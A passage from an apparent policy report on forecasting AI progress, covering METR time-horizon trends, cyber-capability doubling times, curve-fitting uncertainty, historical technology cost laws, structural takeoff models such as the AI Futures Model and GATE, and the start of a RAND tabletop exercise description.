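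ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it had, those people would have finished quickly, so the hard tasks would look shorter than they are and the true growth would be faster than METR reports.

The same multiple of human time may also add more difficulty for an AI system at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly with that logarithm elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed the flat range between 2023 and early 2025, which may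 have made growth in those years look faster than it was, but this cannot explain the growth since then. METR's table lists time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling every 113 days.

Newer results give a rough check on the three lines. From 12 hours in February 2026, the 89-day line reaches a 40-hour week in July 2026, the 131-day line in September, and the 196-day line in January 2027. According to Faisal's account of METR's November update, recent models have already reached about a week, which is ahead of the slowest line. The update is weak evidence about which of the two faster lines is right, because METR had changed its tasks again and may have tested the models some time after their release. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* extrapolated that within five years AI agents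 would do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. The horizon has reached about a week in under two years, but a 50% success rate on METR's tasks is an easier standard than doing a large fraction of all such software work.

### Cyber tasks, the Epoch index and real work

For officials worried about hospital networks, the most relevant series comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It applies METR's method to its own cyber tasks, using experts' estimates of how long each would take a human specialist. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the length of task models complete half the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated a doubling time of roughly eight months and called this an upper bound, so growth might be faster. It also warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

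By May 2026, when the institute published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and the newest models had already exceeded that faster trend. Over two years, task length grows eightfold with an eight-month doubling time and 34-fold with a 4.7-month one. A ministry that planned its defences around the eight-month estimate would have prepared for attacks about a quarter as long as those projected from the 4.7-month estimate.

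Epoch AI found a similar speed-up with a different measure in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The Russian technology site iXBT gives two later figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Using the rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling of the 80% horizon, growth before April 2024 was equivalent to a doubling every 7.6 months, and the two rates iXBT gives are equivalent to doublings every 4.3 and 3.7 months.

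These rates are close to METR's long-run and recent rates, which makes a speed-up around 2024 more credible. The match is weaker evidence for any particular doubling time, because it results partly from how points were converted to hours.

The trend in real work depends on which success rate the analyst follows. OpenAI estimates that from March to October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In a rough fit of METR's logistic curve through the middle of each band, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because success improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The small rise in the 80% horizon fits Naam's argument that real work improves more slowly than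 test scores.

With only two bands at each date, the curve fits them exactly, which leaves no data to test it. According to iXBT, OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. If they gave them harder tasks, the success rates understate the progress. Still, a company that needs reliable agents and an attacker who can try many times could draw quite different trends from the same data.

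### Straight lines and curves

The projections so far all assume exponential growth, but other curves may fit the data just as well. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* tests this with a Bayesian reanalysis, which starts from a broad range of possible values and narrows it using the data. Unlike METR's analysis, it estimates everything together. It gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty based on how long the task takes humans plus a random amount, so two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

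The reanalysis then fits four curves to the growth of ability. A linear curve means exponential growth in the horizon, and a quadratic curve means growth that keeps accelerating. A power-law curve can bend either way, and here it bends upwards. A saturating curve levels off at a ceiling. All four fit about equally well, with nearly identical calibration and scores on held-out results that differ by at most about six points. However, they give very different dates for a 50% success rate.

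| Growth of ability | One-month tasks | 95% interval | 125-year tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
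| Saturating | Almost never | – | Almost never | – |

Some forecasters use the 125-year task as the threshold for an AI that could take over a company's programming. The linear and quadratic curves give dates ten months apart for month-long tasks and 31 months apart for this one. Each interval assumes its own curve is right and covers only the uncertainty in that curve's parameters. An official who sees only one row therefore misses the uncertainty about which curve to use, including the possibility that AI never reaches the threshold.

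The linear curve has a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. This matches METR's 131 days, yet the curve reaches a one-month time horizon more than a year after June 2027, the date in the earlier example. One reason is that the main analysis ends with GPT-5.2, before Opus 4.6 raised the starting point. Much of the remaining gap may come from different definitions of "month", since 730 clock hours is about two doublings more than 167 working hours. The table is therefore more useful for comparing the curves with each other than for its dates.

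A METR researcher replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that only the linear curve and a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the whole period well. When the reanalysis added the older models, the gap between the four scores narrowed to about three points, but the longer record had a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well. Two straight lines that meet at the kink might fit better, though the reanalysis did not test this. The two lines would project a constant fast rate from now on, whereas a quadratic fitted to the same points would project ever shorter doubling times.

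The post's title also claims that METR's 80% horizons are ten times too long. A model might succeed 80% of the time on a task of typical difficulty for its length but do worse on a task picked at random, because unusually hard tasks lower its average more than unusually easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis gives an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones, compared with METR's 15 minutes. METR's researcher replied that METR's method is closer to measuring random tasks, because it fits the curve to easy and hard tasks of each length together. The reanalyst agreed that describing METR's number as a typical-task horizon had been wrong.

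A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model, whose 80% horizons for random tasks were about twice METR's. The statistician suspected that the two models disagreed because the reanalysis mixes tasks that people had completed with tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated. Errors in the estimates then look like real differences in difficulty. Only about five of the 30 longest tasks have measured human times, so the dispute will be hard to settle without timing people on more tasks. The dispute also affects dates, since moving from typical to random tasks delays the 80% crossing dates by 10 to 20 months, depending on the curve.

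The reanalysis also fitted a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but the data barely moved the estimate of that date from the analyst's starting assumption. A curve that levels off is also hard to test, because it looks exponential while it is still far below its ceiling. METR's results cannot rule out either curve, so an analyst needs a reason beyond those results to prefer a particular shape.

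### The record of other technologies

Other technologies have much longer records. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of making an aircraft fell by a constant percentage each time total production doubled. Wright's law gives the cost of a unit as *C* = *C*₁*x*^(−*w*), where *x* is cumulative production and *C*₁ is the cost of the first unit. If *w* is 0.32, each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%. Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, a period he revised to two years in 1975. Researchers now use the name more broadly to describe a steady annual percentage fall in the cost of any technology.

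Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared these laws with four others in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They collected cost and production records for 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronics and energy equipment. For each year in the records, they fitted each law using only the data available at that time and compared its forecasts with what happened. Wright's law made the most accurate forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate.

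The two laws performed similarly because production usually grew exponentially. If production grows at a steady rate *g*, Wright's law implies that cost falls at the steady rate *wg*, which is Moore's law. When the growth of production changes, Moore's law still has costs falling at the same rate, while under Wright's law they fall more slowly if firms build less and faster if a government buys more. Extending a line fitted to AI progress by date relies on the same unstated assumption, that spending and computing power will keep growing roughly as they have.

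Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how far such forecasts should miss. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by an average amount plus a random shock. If the shocks have standard deviation *K*, and the forecaster estimates the average change from *m* past years, then the variance of the forecast error *τ* years ahead is

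*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* term comes from new shocks, which add up over time, and the *τ*²/*m* term comes from the error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats every year. With shocks of 15% and ten years of data, a typical error (one standard deviation) is a factor of 1.2 after one year, 1.5 after five and 2.0 after ten.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies that had improved steadily. The errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead, much as the formula predicts, but were somewhat larger because years of unusually fast or slow improvement tended to cluster. After they added a term for this clustering, the errors for very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution.

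With a short record, error in the drift soon dominates the forecast error. The formula's two terms are equal when the forecast distance equals the length of the record, and the drift term is larger beyond that point. Suppose a typical error for AI time horizons is a factor of two after one year. With three years of data, the formula gives a typical error of a factor of nine after five years. With seven years of data, the factor is about seven, provided the older years still reflect how AI improves.

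A random walk also changes where the projection starts. Farmer and Lafond start from the latest observation because they treat past shocks as permanent, whereas a regression line may pass above or below that observation. If Opus 4.6 is above the line because of a real jump in ability, the projection should start from its 12 hours, but the line is a better starting point if a few tasks happened to suit it. METR's error bars are wide enough to allow either explanation.

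Two problems make it hard to apply these results to AI with much confidence. Researchers find long cost records mostly for technologies that succeeded, so the sample probably makes progress look more regular than it is. AI time horizons have also grown far faster than almost any technology in the sample improved. Transistor prices, among the fastest to fall, took more than a year to halve, while a time horizon that doubles every 131 days grows about sevenfold in a year.

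### When the regularities broke

Processor clock speeds rose from about five megahertz in the late 1970s to over three gigahertz in the early 2000s, then nearly stopped rising because faster chips produced more heat than manufacturers could remove. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. Extrapolating from the early 2000s would have given roughly the right transistor counts but badly wrong clock speeds within a few years.

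Costs can also rise with experience. Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, found that French reactors became more expensive to build as the programme went on, even though France had standardised its designs and was building many reactors. Solar module prices stopped falling for several years in the mid-2000s, when manufacturers ran short of purified silicon, and then fell steeply.

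Progress can also break from a trend by speeding up. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $7 million in late 2007 to under $10,000 four years later, after laboratories adopted a new generation of machines. Extending the earlier trend would have missed almost all of this fall. An analyst who studied only the fitted curve had little warning of any of these breaks, because their causes lay outside it, in the physics of chips, the supply of silicon or a new machine.

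*METR Time Horizons* suggests a possible cause of this kind for AI. Developers have been spending a growing share of their computing budgets on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The post forecasts that time horizons will grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027, once that share is sizable.

### What a trend can support

A more basic problem is that the trend covers only what current systems can do to some degree. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that observers have repeatedly mistaken the strengths of current systems for the limits of future ones. In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne expected computers to do best at tasks where a programmer could specify the procedure for each contingency. Deep learning then produced systems that learn tasks nobody knows how to specify this way. In the 2010s a popular account described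 AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction, just before the field's focus shifted to systems that generate text and images. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and could not do did not mention programming, mathematics or image generation.

Erdil sees the same mistake in the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu starts with the share of tasks exposed to language models, keeps the fraction that would be worth automating, and multiplies by the expected savings. Erdil considers this reasonable for a slightly better version of today's models, but thinks it leaves out every task that AI will learn to do during those ten years.

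These examples all come from people who expected too little, but the opposite error is also easy to find. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Erdil's own alternative is also very uncertain. It assumes that discovering algorithms as good as the brain's will take somewhere between the amount of computing developers have used so far and 10⁴⁵ operations, an upper limit based on evolution, with every power of ten in that range equally likely. This gives about a 20% chance of success by 2030, which Erdil halves to allow for errors in the model. But if the upper limit were 10³⁵, the method would give over 40% before halving.

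Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at a minimal level, which now include cyberattacks and software projects. For these tasks, a trend gives officials a useful range over a year or so. If the leading horizon grows at one of METR's three doubling times, it will reach about 44, 83 or 206 hours by February 2027. A reliable measurement well below 44 hours would mean that growth had been slower than even the long-run rate.

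The trend is much weaker evidence about work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's account of METR's November update, some abilities kept growing exponentially while models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. A computer can check whether a break-in succeeded more easily than it can grade a decision about which hospital systems to shut down during an attack, so it is easier to train AI to break in. Officials should therefore not assume that AI will get better at defending a hospital as quickly as it gets better at attacking one.

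## Modelling the causes of progress

Analysts build structural models to represent the causes of progress and how each affects the others. Unlike fitted trends, these models let officials explore what would happen if investors stopped paying for bigger data centres, or if AI systems took over much of the research that improves them.

In most structural models of AI, companies use computing power and research staff to find better ways of training AI. Better methods and larger training runs produce more capable systems, which then do some of the research. Modellers disagree mainly about how strong this feedback loop is.

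### Computing power and better methods

Modellers measure the quality of training methods by algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to train a system of a given ability. Effective compute is *A* multiplied by the computing used in training, so a company that trains with four times the computing and twice the efficiency has eight times the effective compute.

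In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect estimates of both inputs. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, according to a 2024 estimate. They calculate from Epoch's data that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises about 4.5 points with each doubling of effective compute. These figures imply a rise of about 17 points a year, close to the 14 to 16 that Epoch and OpenAI have measured.

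As a first estimate, if training compute stopped growing while efficiency kept tripling, the index would rise only about seven points a year. By the rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling of the time horizon, the two doublings from week-long to month-long tasks would then take about 17 months instead of seven. The real delay would probably be longer, because researchers need computing power to test new methods, so a company that stopped buying chips would also find better methods more slowly.

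### The feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues describe the search for better methods with an equation that the economist Charles Jones developed in 1995 for technology in general:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* *R*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

The left side is how fast efficiency, *A*, improves. *R* is research effort, *λ* sets how much extra effort helps, *β* sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *c* is a constant. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *c* *R*^*λ* *A*^(−*β*). If *λ* and *β* are both 1, the growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles unless research effort doubles too. Economists have found this pattern in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more researchers.

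AI changes the equation because a more capable system adds to research effort. Suppose that each 1% rise in efficiency raises research effort by *k*%. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λk* − *β*), and progress speeds up without any growth in staff or computing power if

(*λ*/*β*) × *k* > 1

If the left side is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. The ratio *λ*/*β* is the return to research. When it equals 1, doubling research effort eventually leaves efficiency twice as high as it would otherwise have been.

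In the simplest case of full automation, *k* is 1 because AI systems do all the research and doubling their efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Whether progress accelerates then depends on the return to research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates this return by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. It finds that software has probably improved faster, so the return is above 1 and full automation could set off accelerating progress. Cunningham and colleagues put the return at about 1, because staff and computing for experiments have each grown about threefold a year, roughly as fast as software has improved. A return of exactly 1 would give steady exponential growth, so a modest error in either growth rate could change the conclusion.

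### Bottlenecks

The simplest case also assumes that AI speeds up every part of research. If AI does a share *p* of the work at *s* times the human speed, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does 80% of research work at 20 times human speed, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.2 + 0.8/20), or about 4.2. If it does only 50%, the factor is 1.9. Even infinitely fast AI would give a speed-up of no more than 5 at 80% automation and 2 at 50%, because people would still do the remaining tasks at their old pace. With AI at 20 times human speed, going from 80% to 95% automation raises the speed-up from 4.2 to 10.3. Research could therefore speed up only modestly for years and then very quickly as AI takes over the last few tasks.

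Experiments may be the hardest part of AI research to speed up, because they need chips as well as labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, unlimited AI programmers can at most double its speed. This calculation assumes that the share of time spent waiting stays fixed, which is too pessimistic if researchers can switch to questions that need fewer experiments. They would have good reason to switch once AI programmers were abundant.

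Some improvements also have a limit. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient, however many AI systems work on it. Other improvements may help only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better methods stop adding to capability once they need more training compute than is available. Automated researchers could then discover excellent methods that nobody had enough chips to use. These limits make temporary spurts of progress more likely than the equation alone suggests.

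### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson combined these factors in a single model in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The model divided AI research into many tasks and assumed that AI could do more of them as effective compute grew. The main inputs were the effective compute needed to automate every task, which Davidson estimated by comparison with the human brain, and the gap between that amount and the amount needed to automate 20% of tasks. Other inputs included growth in spending and the returns to research on chips and software. The output was a date for each level of automation.

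Suppose the gap is a factor of 10,000 in effective compute, and each tenfold rise automates another 20% of tasks. At the growth rates above, effective compute rises about 13.5-fold a year, so AI would go from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them in about three and a half years. Feedback shortens this, because each newly automated task speeds up the research that leads to the next.

Nobody knows the inputs precisely, so Davidson also used Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. As a small example, the extrapolations in the previous section combined three doubling times with two starting horizons to give six dates for month-long tasks, four in 2027 and two in 2028. If an analyst considers all six equally likely, the probability that the capability arrives by the end of 2027 is four in six, or 67%. A full simulation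 does the same with thousands of random draws and dozens of inputs.

Adding more runs smooths the curve but can't correct errors in the model. All six dates were calculated assuming exponential growth, so the 67% leaves out the possibility that growth levels off. The draws also need realistic correlations. If the inputs that favour early automation tend to occur together, drawing them independently will produce too few extreme results.

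With Davidson's chosen settings, the model projected AGI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson assumed, and updating those inputs moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Because the equations stayed the same, the shift of about a decade came from assumptions about input trends, which could not be checked within Davidson's model.

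### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published its own model in December 2025. It extrapolates METR's time horizons instead of using the comparison with the brain, and it measures their growth against effective compute rather than calendar time. The projected horizon therefore grows more slowly when growth in computing power slows, and faster when AI speeds up research.

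The model has three stages. In the first, AI becomes an Automated Coder, able to replace a company's entire programming staff. In the second, its research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. In the third, it improves itself past superintelligence to the limits of intelligence. The model calculates research effort by multiplying the number of experiments a company can run by their average value. Better coding increases the number of experiments until computing power runs short, and better taste increases their average value.

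Users set the current time horizon and its doubling time, the horizon an Automated Coder would need, future growth in computing power and staff, and how quickly research taste improves. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of these values and the rest are intuitive guesses. The simulated distribution therefore partly reflects the modellers' subjective uncertainty.

Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, publishes the model's results before and after adjusting them by personal judgement. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a median date of late 2030 for an Automated Coder. Lifland moves the median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data, and moves the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Few forecasts let readers see, as this one does, how much of the result comes from the equations and how much from judgement.

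The later stages are even less certain. In the median case, improvements in taste alone can't sustain an acceleration, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of simulations each doubling is faster than the last, including 17% in which the time shrinks by about a third or more with each doubling. Among simulations in which AI masters coding in 2027, that 17% rises to 35%, because some inputs speed up progress both before and after AI masters coding. Officials preparing for AI to reach that stage early should therefore allow less time for the later stages. Kokotajlo is less sure of this link and suspects that progress could also be very fast if AI masters coding late, because companies would have accumulated far more chips by then.

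### The most sensitive input

One input, *d*, sets how many doublings of effective compute each doubling of the time horizon requires, relative to the one before. If *d* is 1, every doubling of the horizon requires the same number, and steady growth in effective compute produces exponential growth in the horizon. If *d* is 0.92, each requires 8% fewer than the last. The first 20 doublings of the horizon then require about ten times as many doublings of effective compute as the first alone, instead of 20 times as many, and an infinite number would require only 12.5 times as many.

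The projected date of superintelligence depends heavily on *d*. With the model's default settings, changing *d* from 0.92 to 1 moves the date from July 2034 to after 2045. With another group of settings, chosen to produce a very early arrival, changing *d* from 0.85 to 1 moves it from December 2027 to November 2034. METR's data can't be used to determine which value is right, since curves with *d* below 1 and curves with *d* equal to 1 fit the past about equally well.

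The AI Futures Project prefers a value below 1 because, if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite, which exponential growth never reaches. This argument is strongest if AI fails at long tasks because they are difficult. It may also fail because they have many steps. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making an unrecoverable mistake in each hour's worth of work. Its 80% horizon is about 223 hours. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, but no error rate above zero makes it infinite. METR's longest tasks are both harder and longer than its short ones, so its results don't show whether difficulty or length matters more.

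The effect of this choice depends on how fast the horizon doubles. In Kokotajlo's own test, assuming exponential growth delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, with the other inputs unchanged. If the horizon also doubles every four months, as it has recently, the date is 2030. The horizon that an Automated Coder needs is just as unclear. Kokotajlo asks whether one month is enough or whether it would take 100 years, a difference of about ten doublings, or roughly three and a half years at four months per doubling.

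### titotal's critique of the earlier model

The December model replaced one that the same group had published in April 2025 with AI 2027, a story about which Lifland gave some background in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He explained that the story's dates were close to its lead author's median when the writing began. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal examined the April model's equations and code and published a detailed critique.

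titotal mainly criticised the assumption of accelerating growth. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings took ten times as long as the first. If the first takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 seconds. The starting horizon therefore had little effect on the forecast, though it should have been central to it. titotal also argued that the curve fitted past horizons poorly and that the model's assumptions about how much AI was already speeding up research didn't match the historical record.

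Lifland accepted some of the errors titotal found but defended accelerating growth on theoretical grounds. The December model keeps accelerating growth as the default, lets users switch to exponential growth, and changes much else. With median inputs, the old model predicted a superhuman coder (a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder) in January 2027, and the new one predicts it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year delay as follows.

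| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect from AI doing research before it masters coding | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments limited by computing power | 1 year |
| New estimates for other inputs, mainly growth in the time horizon | 1 year |

The largest change corrected two problems. The old model left out diminishing returns to software research, so doubling research speed permanently doubled the growth of efficiency. It also gave AI systems too large a role in research long before they could match human programmers, partly because of a bug. By comparison, switching the old model to exponential growth delays its projected date by only 20 months.

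The old model's simulations could not reveal these faults, because every run contained them. Lifland had allowed for such faults by setting a personal median of 2030, later than the model's median of December 2028. That adjustment was in the right direction, but it relied on one modeller's sense of how often such models go wrong. A blogger did much of the work of testing this model. Sarma and colleagues want independent experts to test influential models of AI progress as thoroughly as they test climate and economic models.

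### GATE and the wider economy

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, described in *GATE* (2025), calculates future investment, which the models described so far largely take as given. Investment buys chips and research, which raise effective compute. More effective compute allows AI to do a larger share of the economy's tasks, with more digital workers on each one. Output rises, and the economy reinvests part of it in AI. The equations for better chips and software have the same form as the equation above, with spending in place of research effort.

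In the model, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, AI and other investment to benefit consumers as much as possible over time. Users can change the planner's patience, the compute needed for full automation, the returns to research and dozens of other inputs. The outputs include economic growth, investment, the size of the largest training run and the share of tasks that AI can do. Officials can also simulate a cap on training runs or a tax on chips and compare the results.

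Bottlenecks apply here too, because an economy that automates some tasks still needs the others. The input *ρ* measures how easily plentiful work on one task makes up for scarce work on another, and the default in *GATE*, −0.65, means it does not do so very easily. If AI supplies unlimited labour for 30% of tasks and people all move to the other 70%, the standard formula for combining tasks gives an effective labour supply of 0.7^(1/*ρ* − 1), or about 2.5 times its old level. If people can't change tasks, it rises to only 1.7 times its old level. A 2.5-fold increase over five years is growth of about 20% a year. In a review for Epoch, the economist Ben Golub describes this change as labour becoming something an economy can accumulate, as it already accumulates machines. He also lists complementary tasks, adjustment costs and physical limits as constraints on it.

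Potlogea and Ho (2025), two members of the *GATE* team, report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the *GATE* model's simulated economy grows by more than 20% a year once AI has automated about 30% of tasks. But they think the model's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely to be right. The model's recommended investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion promised for OpenAI's Stargate project.

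To make the results more realistic, Epoch added three optional features. In the first, investors capture only part of the value of research. In the second, they are unsure how much work AI can ever automate. In the third, displaced workers can't change tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks. The first two together lower initial investment, but only to about 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world is investing too little. It could equally mean that investors know about obstacles missing from the model. *GATE* leaves out competition between companies, shortages of training data and regulation, and it assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate every task.

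Epoch AI describes the outputs as conditional forecasts that don't represent its own expectations, and considers the general patterns more reliable than the numbers. For officials, the most useful results are probably comparisons, such as how far a tax on chips delays automation in an otherwise identical simulation. Even the accuracy of these comparisons depends on the planner responding to the tax as real companies would.

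*GATE* calculates one path for each group of settings. Users can load preset values from the 5th, 50th or 95th percentile of the estimates for each input, but the result isn't at the same percentile of the outcome. For example, if five independent inputs have equal effects and bell-shaped distributions, fewer than one random simulation in 8,000 would exceed the result of setting all five to their 95th percentile. Analysts should therefore not present the paths from the 5th and 95th percentile presets to a minister as a 90% range. To get a range, an analyst has to draw the inputs at random and run the model many times.

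RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* does this with a different growth model, simulating the economy from 2025 to 2045. If businesses adopt AI agents, the economy grows on average 3.8 percentage points faster each year than if they use AI only as a tool, and by 2045 it is nearly four times larger than in the tool-only case. A constant gap of 3.8 points would make it only about twice as large after 20 years. A few simulations with explosive growth can cause this kind of mismatch between averages, so officials should ask for the median as well.

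### Whether the loop is already strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues examine how close AI research is to meeting the condition for self-sustaining progress. If the return to research is 1, each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15% to meet it. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

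The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported a gain of between 1.4 and two times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point.

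The 15% threshold is uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency has been improving, and published estimates of that rate vary widely. The table gives the threshold for four of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
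| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, a gain of 9% would be enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise this threshold, and effort may well be growing faster now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how much they spend on staff, experiments and running AI for research.

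A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. At 9% per point, *k* is about 0.56. With *λ* and *β* taken as 1, each doubling of efficiency would take about 35% longer than the last if staff and computing power stopped growing. If research staff and computing for experiments kept growing at their old pace, efficiency would eventually grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would without AI's help (1/(1 − 0.56)). METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 is therefore compatible with a loop that would fade without new investment.

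The loop also appears to be getting stronger. Anthropic compared how well its models and human researchers choose the next step in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. This is direct evidence about research taste, which the AI Futures Model treats as the main driver of fast progress. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun but could begin soon.

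### From capability to output

Such an acceleration might at first stay within a few fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities alone can keep the loop going, so AI might advance very quickly in programming and mathematics while improving slowly at work that is harder to check.

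Better tools can also raise output by much less than they speed up a single task. Suppose AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, but coding is about 36% of the work behind a software release. If testing, design and approval take as long as before, the bottleneck formula gives only 30% more releases. Downloads might not rise at all, since they also depend on demand for more software.

AI's effect on whole companies has been small so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. *GATE*'s 23% growth in a single year is much higher, partly because its digital workers start producing as soon as computing power and cost allow, while real firms have to reorganise first.

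Slow adoption can also weaken the loop, because companies pay for chips with money from customers and from investors who expect more customers. Local opposition adds to the delay, and in the United States it led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Attackers do not need customers or a legal department's approval, so the time businesses take to adopt a new capability probably overstates the time before its first use in an attack.

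## Simulating what people and institutions do

The future of a technology also depends on decisions that capability curves don't include. Suppose AI systems can do month-long projects by the middle of 2027. The threat to hospitals will then depend on whether the developer releases its system, whether a rival steals it and whether a government restricts it, and each of these actors will react to the others. Analysts can include a cap on training runs in a structural model, but they can't use the model to predict whether any government would impose the cap or a rival would respect it.

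Forecasts usually leave out such choices too. Sarma and colleagues point out that officials who learn an event has a 20% chance of happening still know little about whether a particular policy would change that chance, and they think this is partly why decision-makers have underused forecasts. Analysts study these choices either by asking people to make them in a game or by programming simulated actors to make them.

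### An exercise from briefing to debrief

In RAND's Day After AGI tabletop exercises, people take roles and talk through an imagined crisis. The Robot Insurgency exercise is the closest to the hospital budget question. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs that began in spring 2025. A run takes two hours and needs 10 to 16 players, who don't have to prepare.

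The players act as members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. They represent their departments' interests but don't have to imitate any real office-holder. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting.

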